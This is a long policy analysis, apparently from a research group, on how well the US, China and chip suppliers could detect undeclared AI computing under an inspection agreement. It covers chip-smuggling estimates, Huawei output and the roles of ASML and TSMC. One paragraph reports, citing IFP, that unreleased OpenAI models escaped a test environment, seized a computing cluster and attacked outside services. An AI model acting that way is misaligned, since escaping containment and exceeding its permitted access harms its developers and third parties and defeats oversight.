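The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made recommendations in 2026 that suggest further gaps. It wants the CIA, NSA and FBI to collect more on Chinese regulators, laboratory leaders, laboratories' computer systems and chip companies. Staff from these agencies would work in one organization with shared computer systems, and analysts would have access to all the raw intelligence on Chinese technology. IFP also wants the agencies to develop their own ways to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and what they use it for. It compares this to how American intelligence tracks nuclear material to support international inspectors.

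People don't usually recommend things that already work well, so this is some evidence that American agencies can't yet do all of it. But the evidence is indirect, because think tanks seldom know about the most secret programs and may recommend work already under way. Mulligan, who left the CIA in 2014, also says the article makes few claims about what the agency does now.

### Can only one side see?

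The table gives a rough judgment of which country can learn more about the other. Most of the entries are inferences.

| Type of collection | Chip supply chains | Data centers | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Little use to either | Good for both on large sites, poor on small or disguised ones | Little use to either |
| Interception and hacking | Useful to both, with no clear leader | Useful to both, with no clear leader | China has the longer public record; most American work is secret |
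| Human sources | Useful to both | Probably easier for China | Probably easier for China |
| Export-control and customs records | Large American advantage, except for chips China makes itself | May give a delivery address | Little use to either |
| Company cooperation | American advantage, through chip designers and allies' companies | Each country knows its own sites best | Each country knows its own laboratories best |
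| Open sources | Partial for both | Better for China, because of American permits, courts and press | Mixed: American companies are easier to watch, Chinese models easier to download |

If this is roughly right, the United States and China can each see some of the other's AI computing. The United States probably knows more about the chips that reach China than China knows about American purchases. China probably finds it easier to learn about American buildings, and perhaps laboratories, than the United States does to learn about Chinese ones.

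The United States may still be much better than China at finding a small site that the other government has deliberately hidden, but no public evidence settles this. The sources China can use most easily, such as building permits and newspapers, would be least useful against a secret American government project, and nobody outside the two governments knows how good their other sources are.

### Seeing, proving and sharing

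People who say a country "can't detect" a violation may mean that it can't see the violation, can't prove it, or won't tell anyone about it.

The CIA probably could not see into parts of the Chinese government after 2010. The surprise over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is a less convincing example of a gap in American intelligence. The Washington Times reported that OpenAI, before releasing its first reasoning model, told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later, so the estimate was correct, but OpenAI had expected an American company to catch up first. Intercepted messages may not help much when people are watching the wrong country.

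Intelligence agencies can also struggle to prove what they suspect. Investigators hunting for the CIA traitor focused on one former officer but could not gather enough evidence for an arrest at the time. The CIA official in charge of catching spies had reason to be careful, because in the 1990s the FBI had wrongly suspected CIA officer Brian Kelley of spying for Russia when the real spy was an FBI agent. An agency can be fairly sure that something is wrong and still accuse the wrong person or send inspectors to the wrong building.

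A government may also have good evidence and keep it secret to protect its source. If only one engineer knows about the computers in the smelter, an accurate tip could get that engineer killed. The CIA knows this risk well, because China reportedly killed or imprisoned many of its sources between 2010 and 2012. IFP thinks that even analysts inside the American government need wider access to raw intelligence, and a foreign inspector would presumably get less access than they do.

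When inspectors receive no tip, they can't tell whether a government knows nothing, is protecting a source, or lacks proof. Each problem needs a different remedy. More satellites might help a government that knows nothing, and better protection for sources might help one that is afraid of exposing them. If only proof is missing, quick access to the building might be enough.

### What China could say about American models

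Suppose an American company trains a model that breaks an agreement and uses it only internally. China could learn from public documents that the company had a large data center. China could easily share this information, but it wouldn't prove much, because the data center could also serve ordinary customers.

To learn about the model itself, China would need an insider or a successful hack. Distillation, a cheaper method, works only on models that the developer lets outsiders use. A company using it puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. The White House said in April that foreign entities, principally in China, were doing this to American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Lohn argues that China has a stronger motive to steal an unreleased model, because theft is the only way to find out what it can do, but doesn't report that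 China has stolen one.

A secret model's own activity might sometimes reveal it. In July 2026, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. IFP says that neither of the two main state AI safety laws, California's and New York's, would have required OpenAI to disclose this. A foreign agency watching the right networks might have noticed the attacks without a source inside OpenAI.

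The strongest evidence China could give inspectors of a secret American model would be a copy of it. Inspectors could run the copy and measure its abilities, but they would still have to establish who trained it. Checking it against a list of declared models would not settle this, because neither a secret American model nor a Chinese forgery would be on the list.

If China told inspectors about an American model it had stolen, it would also be admitting to the theft, and the company would presumably find and fix the security hole. A government that had stolen a very capable model might prefer to keep quiet and use it. So China could know a good deal about undisclosed American models but tell inspectors almost none of it.

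### Where other countries stand

Britain is probably America's best-informed ally. GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, has shared intercepts with American agencies since the 1940s, in a group that also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some American models before their release, so a few British officials know about some models before the public does. But both kinds of knowledge depend on American cooperation. If Britain backed up an American tip about China, inspectors would have to ask whether both governments were relying on the same intercept.

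Israel has its own spy satellites and exceptional reach inside Iran. Feith notes that it reportedly hid drones and weapons there before attacking in 2025. There is no public record of Israel having similar reach in China. Intelligence services build up sources where they expect threats, so a service's success in one country is weak evidence that it could succeed in another.

Russia has satellites, skilled hackers and long experience of spying on the United States. Apart from China, it may be the country most likely to catch the United States hiding AI computing. But it is also an American adversary and a Chinese partner, so inspectors would doubt its motives as they would China's.

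Japan has operated its own reconnaissance satellites since 2003 and supplies important chipmaking equipment and materials. Japan has not had a large foreign espionage service like the CIA, which limits what it could learn about a disguised site. France, Germany, India and South Korea also have imaging satellites, so several governments could check a claim about a large data center without asking the United States or China for images.

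Some countries could contribute without spying. Chinese companies use computing power abroad as well as at home, and a host government such as Malaysia's can inspect the data centers on its territory and read their electricity meters.

Taiwan knows a lot about the chip trade, and its intelligence service has worked with the NSA. Former officials told The New York Times that Chinese spies infiltrated Taiwanese intelligence and compromised NSA surveillance there around the time the CIA was losing its sources. Every additional government that handles a secret gives the other side another place to steal it, which is one reason agencies might hesitate to share their best information with an inspectorate.

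## How accurate outside estimates of Chinese chips and AI have been

Officials and private analysts have made many public claims about Chinese chips and AI, and some are now old enough to check. Their accuracy matters to an inspectorate because it would receive tips from these officials' governments and probably hire from the same small group of analysts.

Private analysts usually explain how they reached their estimates. An official speaking in public may be repeating an intelligence estimate, simplifying it or defending a policy, and listeners can't tell which. The intelligence estimates stay secret, so the accuracy of officials' public claims is only indirect evidence of how accurate those estimates are.

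### Huawei's phone chip

In August 2023, Huawei started selling a phone whose main processor came from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, identified the processor as a 7-nanometer chip. "7-nanometer" refers to a generation of chipmaking that TSMC had reached in 2018, and American export controls aimed to stop China from reaching it. In September, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House committee that the government had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometer chips at scale.

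Raimondo's statement underestimated what SMIC could do. By July 2025, SMIC was making most of Huawei's chips, including its AI chips, according to the Epoch AI article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips reportedly worked, but that was enough to supply a large business. Raimondo may have accurately described the evidence she had seen, but TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022. Taking a chip apart can show that a factory is able to make it, but not how many it makes.

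### How many AI chips Huawei makes

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to produce its Ascend AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). He warned lawmakers not to take comfort in that figure, because China was catching up quickly.

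Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, four times Kessler's maximum, according to figures from the market research company IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The Decoder also reported that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had projected 805,000. Other private analysts were less accurate. Blablová and Rahman cited a target of 400,000, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption.

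Kessler may have been wrong by less than a factor of four, because a company can ship chips its suppliers made earlier. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC. Kessler may also have meant only the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, which combines two dies. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cited people who expected up to a million dies in 2025, and about 300,000 910Cs for customers and Huawei's own use. Those 910Cs would need 600,000 dies. If the other 400,000 went into single-die chips, Huawei would have 700,000 chips.

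The same output could therefore be 300,000, 700,000 or a million, depending on what one counts. An inspectorate that received one of these numbers without a definition couldn't compare it with China's declaration. Kessler's figure was much too low as an estimate of Huawei's chip sales, but it is still unclear whether it was too low for what Chinese factories could make.

Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it still couldn't meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026), but says it now outsells Nvidia in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Somala and Bye, in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. Huawei could still lead in China because Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere, and each is more powerful than a Huawei chip.

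### What DeepSeek used

In December 2024, DeepSeek said that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. At $2 an hour, this came to about $5.6 million. DeepSeek noted that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many news stories didn't mention this. In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

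Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought they included H800s and weaker H20s, and put the cost of the company's servers at about $1.6 billion. These estimates don't contradict what DeepSeek said about V3, because a company can train a model on only some of its chips. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips, which would take about 57 days to provide 2.788 million chip-hours.

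Outsiders can partly check DeepSeek's figure, because anyone can download V3. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a piece of text). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek said it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

At 16-bit precision, the reported chip-hours could in theory have supplied about 10^25 operations. DeepSeek would have needed to use a third of that, which is an ordinary rate. The claim is therefore plausible, although the number of tokens comes only from DeepSeek. People who took $5.6 million as the cost of building the company's AI greatly underestimated it. Wang's figure was probably too high if he meant 50,000 actual H100s.

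American officials have made stronger accusations with less public evidence. In June 2025, one told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026, Reuters quoted another as saying that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on banned Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't explain how the government got this information. An inspectorate might receive many tips like this, which name a type of chip and a rough location but offer no evidence. The dispute over DeepSeek's chips is still open because nobody appears to have published a count that outsiders can check.

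### The extreme-ultraviolet prototype

Only ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it is barred from selling them to China. In April 2025, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need many years to develop the technology. In December, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

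If Reuters was right, the prototype already existed when Fouquet spoke. Fouquet could still be right, because ASML took almost two decades to get from a prototype to commercial chips. In September 2026, Somala and Bye still thought export controls would make it unlikely that Huawei could catch up with Nvidia by 2030, which suggests that they don't expect the machine to transform Chinese production soon. It's too early to call either forecast high or low. It is more troubling for inspectors that a machine filling most of a factory floor stayed out of the news for most of a year. It is not publicly known whether American intelligence was aware of it.

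### Counting smuggled chips

In October 2023, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, by the American research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described smuggling as limited but possibly growing. Estimates since then have mostly gone up.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS ran a simulation many times, each time drawing random values for uncertain inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The simulation included small purchases through shell companies and large ones through real cloud businesses that smugglers set up as fronts and that passed on only some of the chips they bought.

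They also found 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers thought the data were probably unreliable. A seller can advertise chips it doesn't have, and several sellers can advertise the same ones.

A month later, two senior Biden administration officials told Bloomberg they believed there were about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in China, and one added that this number wouldn't be terribly concerning. *China’s ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul* (2025), a summary of the Bloomberg story, also describes Chinese plans to install more than 115,000 banned chips in western China. Bloomberg asked more than a dozen people who knew about American investigations or the Chinese black market. None had heard of the plan to put so many chips in Xinjiang, and they doubted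 that smugglers could deliver them.

The officials' number, 25,000 chips, now looks too low. Epoch AI counts the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case as about 80,000 chips. At that rate, the $510 million worth that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025 would hold about 16,000. If the allegation is true, one group moved almost two-thirds of the officials' number in those weeks alone. However, the officials had left government in January, and their information may have been older.

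In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman also thought that smugglers had probably moved only tens of thousands of chips in 2024. Nine months later, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated 169,000 chips for that year and 466,000 in total through 2025. Because many were newer and more powerful than an H100, the total was equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

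Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. The first began with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that total to account for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. For example, if 200,000 of the alleged chips reached China, the estimate would be 250,000 with a detection rate of 80% and 2 million with a rate of 10%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI used a middle value of 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

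The other method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who avoided these sellers.

The allegation method gave a median of 530,000 and the seller method 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results, which made the combined range narrower than either method's. The narrower range is justified if the two methods' errors are independent, but some chips appear in the evidence for both, so the real uncertainty is probably more than fivefold.

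Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, also account for almost 90% of the alleged total. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips when it checked in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them at additional warehouses, without saying how many. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's list of allegations shrinks by about 40%, though Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. Grunewald also reports a newer allegation, from two people who know a Megaspeed executive, that the executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips. Nobody knows how much this overlaps with the other cases.

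In spring 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that smugglers had moved 452,000 H100-equivalents in all. Its analyst had raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro indictment. ChinaTalk's total doesn't independently support Epoch AI's number, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. ChinaTalk also counted the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as 140,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI converted the CNAS model's results to 103,000 because many of the chips were older A100s.

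SemiAnalysis published a larger figure in November 2026, when *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) said that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That would be about 940,000 H100s at the 1.6 kW per H100 used earlier for chips and cooling, or almost 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the rate for Colossus 2, which has newer chips. Either number could be compatible with Epoch AI's range, which stops at the end of 2025.

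Much of the SemiAnalysis data is private. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports it with public trade statistics that it calls "infallible", but these can mislead. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records exporting to China. However, China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia adds to the gap even if the sale is legal. The trade category also includes ordinary servers. The average price of $350,000 to $450,000 on some routes is better evidence of AI servers, because few ordinary servers cost that much.

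Documents that name particular chips support far smaller totals. C4ADS (2026), an American research organization, found 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese university purchases, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. It thinks these figures almost certainly understate the trade. Most of the larger totals therefore come from a few big allegations and from assumptions about trade that nobody observed.

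### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips by source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
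| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

In ChinaTalk's demand-side article of the same name, Nick Corvino started with the work that Chinese AI does. He estimated that answering users' requests and similar tasks kept 237,000 H100-equivalents busy. Deployed chips are idle some of the time, so he divided by 55% to get 431,000. He added 128,000 for training, then divided by 20%, the share of all China's chips he thought were working at a given moment. The result was again 2.8 million, and ChinaTalk took the agreement as a sign that its estimate might be about right.

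The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Corvino seems to have counted idle chips twice. If 20% of the chips are working, the number to divide by 20% is the number working, without the idle ones he had already added. On his own figures, training keeps an average of about 34,000 chips busy over a year:

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 1.4 million

This is half his published total. The 20% is also uncertain, and he gives a range of 10% to 30%. His figure for training starts from DeepSeek's reported chip-hours, which he multiplies by 1.5 because he suspects that Chinese companies understate them.

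A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. An H100 can do 1.979 petaflops at 8-bit precision and half that at 16-bit, so China's total is about 800,000 H100-equivalents if it used the 8-bit measure and about 1.6 million if it used the 16-bit one.

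Without the chips abroad, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million. China's figure is close to that, but less than half of the total that includes them. An agreement would need to settle whether chips abroad count before anyone accused China of leaving chips out.

### Who got it wrong, and in which direction

| Claim | Source | What came out later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of 7-nanometer chips at scale, September 2023 | Official, in public | SMIC made them in volume | Low |
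| At most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025, June 2025 | Official, in public, citing an assessment | About 812,000 shipped, perhaps many with TSMC dies | Low for sales, unclear for Chinese production |
| About 50,000 chips at DeepSeek, January 2025 | Private analysts | No public count | Unknown |
| Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machines many years away, April 2025 | Company executive | A reported prototype, but no known production | Too early to judge |
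| About 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, June 2025 | Private analysts | Epoch AI later estimated 169,000 | Perhaps slightly low |
| About 25,000 banned chips in China, July 2025 | Officials, anonymously | Prosecutors alleged far larger shipments | Probably low |
| Tens of thousands smuggled in 2024, July 2025 | Private analysts | Epoch AI raised this to 169,000 | Probably low |

American officials underestimated China in all three of their claims in the table. Officials who run export controls have a reason to say the controls are working, but Kessler was also asking Congress for money to enforce them, which gave him a reason to make the problem sound serious. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that in late November 2026, White House adviser Kevin Hassett was still saying that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some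 of the most advanced chips had reached China. Federal prosecutors had alleged in March that such chips had reached China.

Private analysts did somewhat better, mainly because they published ranges and revised their estimates. They have interests too. SemiAnalysis sells its data, and CNAS recommends stricter enforcement.

This isn't a fair sample, because people remember the times China surprised them and pay less attention to overestimates. Blablová and Rahman mention the BR100, a Chinese chip that was allegedly the fastest on the market when it came out in 2022 but never went into mass production. So an inspectorate shouldn't simply multiply every American estimate by four. The Washington Times reported that Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, told an audience in 2025 to assume "at all times" that China's best AI is hidden. An inspectorate couldn't adopt that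 assumption, because no inspection could ever prove it wrong.

### What a fivefold range means for an inspector

Chips smuggled into China wouldn't necessarily go undeclared. Smuggling them breaks American law, but Epoch AI notes that selling them inside China is legal, so China could declare them all. To estimate hidden computing, inspectors would have to estimate how much computing China has in total and subtract what it declares.

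Suppose China declared 1.6 million H100-equivalents on its territory. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips add up to about 1.36 million. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggling brings the total to between 1.65 million and almost 3 million, so between about 50,000 and nearly 1.4 million would be missing from the declaration. Inspectors wouldn't know whether to look for fewer than three sites the size of the imaginary smelter or almost seventy. If legal imports, Chinese production and smuggling were all at the bottom of their ranges, nothing would be missing.

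Better national estimates would help, but they wouldn't expose a single hidden site. The smelter's 20,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of 660,000, so even an estimate accurate to within 10% couldn't reveal them. National estimates are more useful for catching a declared total that is far too low. If China declared 500,000 H100-equivalents, the figure would be below ChinaTalk's lowest estimate for Chinese-made chips alone, and inspectors would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

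### Errors about capability and errors about a site

An estimate of what Huawei can produce may be off by a factor of two and still be useful. It also depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as how many chips will work or whether a new machine will. A claim that there are AI chips in the smelter is about one building now, and it is either true or false. (The number of chips may still be wrong.)

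An agency that estimates national totals well may not be good at judging particular sites, and vice versa. It could underestimate Huawei's output by a factor of four but be right about the smelter because it has a source who works there. It could also estimate the national total accurately but send inspectors to the wrong building because someone misread a satellite picture. American officials' habit of underestimating Chinese capability is therefore no reason to expect them to be cautious when they accuse particular sites.

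Bloomberg reporters found plans for data centers in western China in company filings, but people close to the American investigations knew nothing about the one in Xinjiang. Tom's Hardware pointed out that there was no direct proof that China had the 115,000 chips in the plans or would get them. Inspectors with access could count the chips at those sites, but a visit to a single building couldn't establish how many chips Huawei makes or how many smugglers have brought in.

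## What supplier states and companies know

An inspector who wants to know how many AI chips exist could ask the companies that make them. A lithography machine prints patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A factory cuts the wafer into dies, joins the dies to memory ("packaging"), and sends the finished chips to a company that builds servers. Each step produces an invoice, and a few companies issue most of them.

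| Step | Who keeps the records | What they could tell an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Where the machines are |
| Other chipmaking tools | Tokyo Electron (Japan) and several American companies | How much a factory could produce |
| Wafers | TSMC (Taiwan) | Who ordered which design, and how many |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Who bought memory for AI chips |
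| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | How many finished chips came out |
| Servers | Server makers and chip designers | Serial numbers and delivery addresses |

Koopmanschap and Barten think so few companies are involved that inspectors could track every new chip. They deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty issues, which would probably cause most of the difficulties.

Memory companies' sales records would be a useful check on TSMC's records. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the dies and feeds them data quickly. Only three companies make it in large quantities. Each H100 has five stacks, so if the memory companies sold 6 million stacks for H100s and TSMC packaged only a million H100s, inspectors could ask what had happened to the memory for another 200,000. It might be in a stockpile, but hiding the gap would be difficult without help from companies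 in two countries. The memory companies don't normally publish sales in this detail, so an agreement would have to require it.

Tokyo Electron sells machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material before lithography. Its deliveries could point to a factory that had bought its lithography machines secondhand. Governments can already get some information of this kind. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that five Chinese companies under American restrictions were among the big toolmakers' top customers between 2022 and 2024. The committee had sent written questions to ASML and four other companies. The Dutch government told the lower house of its parliament that ASML would decide for itself how to answer.

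Server records give an address but may not name the real user. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, and Aolani had previously owned about $100 million worth of hardware. A delivery note would presumably name Aolani rather than ByteDance, but an order worth 25 times the hardware a customer already owns justifies at least an inquiry.

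### What ASML can see

ASML says it knows the exact location of all 340 extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines it has made, including 26 decommissioned ones, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* ASML monitors the machines online, and only ASML can transport them. *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (Baazil and Koc, 2025), a book by two journalists who covered ASML for Bloomberg, puts more than 100 of them in Taiwan and none in China. It also reports that ASML employees told Dutch officials the machines could be stopped remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

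Chinese factories have hundreds of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC makes very fine patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times. ASML knows where it delivered these machines, and its engineers service many of them. ASML also has software for finding lost productivity in customers' factories, and a large database of performance benchmarks. It is unclear how much of this data leaves a Chinese customer's building.

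A count of machines puts an upper limit on production, but a high one. Suppose that one machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day, and that each wafer needs 40 exposures. (These numbers are invented.) The machine can finish

200 × 20 ÷ 40 = 100 wafers a day

At 30 working AI dies per wafer, this comes to about 1.1 million dies a year. A real factory might spend most of its time on phone chips, so inspectors would also have to know what it printed. The factory's staff know this far better than ASML.

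ASML can also lose track of machines it has sold. The House committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories were upgrading older machines with secondhand parts and outside engineers. American officials need Chinese permission to check where a machine ended up. Getting permission can take months, and Chinese security staff escort the officials.

The Dutch government probably knows less than ASML does, because many exports need no license. ASML would have an invoice for such an export, but the Dutch licensing office might have no record of it. Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch news program, asked ASML about five shipments in 2024 to Chinese companies that the program linked to the defense industry. ASML replied that the items were older, generic parts that required no license. According to Techzine, one part went to an institute that houses China's only national laboratory for military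 chips.

### An American accusation that ASML could help to check

In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (DutchNews.nl, 2026) says American officials wouldn't show Bloomberg any evidence because it was too sensitive. ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part designed specially for one, according to *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri). The Economist reported that some people briefed on the American claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

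The Dutch trade minister told parliament in July that the authorities had no reason to take enforcement action at that point (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). The minister wouldn't say whether Washington had shared any evidence, but agreed that unproven allegations shouldn't guide Dutch export controls.

An AI inspectorate could easily receive a tip like Lutnick's, and this one would be unusually simple to check. Instead of searching China, inspectors could visit the 340 machines on ASML's list, each about the size of a school bus. If all of them were where ASML said, no complete machine on the list could be in China. To check that the list was complete, inspectors could ask the German company Zeiss, the only maker of the mirrors, how many sets it had delivered.

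Parts are much harder to account for than whole machines. Baazil and Koc write that an EUV machine contains more than 100,000 specialized parts from hundreds of companies. The Economist reported that many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but that some believed components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties.

### Did ASML offer to inform on its customers?

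Baazil and Koc are also the source of the story that ASML offered to pass information about China to Washington. In 2023, the Dutch and American governments had an informal agreement to limit DUV sales to China until new export rules took effect. ASML allegedly sold more than the agreement allowed, and Washington then wanted to stop it from servicing machines in China. In the book's account, as summarized in 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, suggested that the company continue the servicing and have its engineers report on what their Chinese customers were doing. An unnamed senior American official described ASML as Washington's "eyes and ears in China."

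ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) denies that it made any such offer or knowingly broke an agreement. Baazil and Koc spoke to more than 100 people on condition of anonymity, and say they never based an important revelation on sources from only one side. However, van der Lugt (2025) writes in *ASML deserved better* that Koc privately admitted that the US government had deliberately leaked the information behind some of Koc's ASML stories. This is one person's account of a conversation, and it doesn't mention the alleged offer. Who broke the informal agreement is also in some doubt, because The Japan Times (2024) reported that the Dutch government had permitted the extra shipments.

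The offer is plausible, since ASML had a lot of business to lose, but no document or named witness seems to support it. There is also no public evidence that ASML's engineers ever reported anything. Still, a Chinese factory manager who had read about the offer would have a good reason to keep the engineers away from anything sensitive.

### How three million TSMC dies reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American sanctions. According to two unnamed people in a Reuters story that TechSpot summarizes, Huawei then gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, which passed them to TSMC. The House Select Committee says Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were its own products and diverted them to Huawei. TSMC made nearly three million of these dies.

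TechInsights, which had identified Huawei's phone chip a year earlier, discovered the scheme in 2024 when it took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. It told TSMC before publishing the finding, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department about two weeks before the story came out that October, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. TSMC also informed the Taiwanese government, according to Evertiq. Two people told Reuters that chips Sophgo had ordered matched the die in the Huawei processor, and that TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo.

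TSMC gives itself more credit. According to Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, the company stressed that it had promptly alerted the American authorities after receiving a suspicious order for a chip that resembled the Huawei processor. Both accounts could be true if the call from TechInsights led TSMC to recheck its orders.

By then it was very late. Each Huawei 910C uses two dies, so three million dies would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs if every die worked and Huawei had the memory. The House committee says the 910C is generally considered comparable to an H100. On those assumptions, Sophgo's orders could have filled the hypothetical smelter 75 times.

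TSMC knew the dies' design and exactly how many it had made, but apparently not who would use them. TechInsights knew that one die had ended up in a Huawei processor, but couldn't tell how many others had. An inspectorate could combine the two kinds of information by regularly buying AI chips, taking them apart and comparing the dies with TSMC's orders.

TSMC might not volunteer to report a diversion, because a supplier that does so may be reporting its own offense. American law allows fines of up to twice the value of an illegal sale, and TechSpot reported that TSMC could have to pay more than $1 billion. An agreement that relied on suppliers would probably have to treat them more leniently when they come forward.

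### Are suppliers neutral?

Suppliers have too much at stake to be neutral. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. An American bill, the MATCH Act, would stop ASML from selling DUV machines there, putting up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls before Washington applied its own law to their companies. China has given itself the power to penalize foreign companies that comply with American export controls. If ASML handed over information about a Chinese customer, China might punish it for disclosing too much, and the United States might punish it if the disclosure was incomplete.

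The two Korean memory companies are in a similar position, because both have large factories in China and need American permission to equip them. Micron is American, so Beijing would be very unlikely to accept its sales records as neutral evidence.

Most supplier governments are also American allies. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that the Dutch joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, the same week they lobbied against the MATCH Act. Some of what the Dutch government knows about China may come from Washington. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that White House officials showed the Dutch prime minister a classified intelligence report during Trump's first term. A Dutch warning about China could therefore repeat an American one, just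 as a British warning could.

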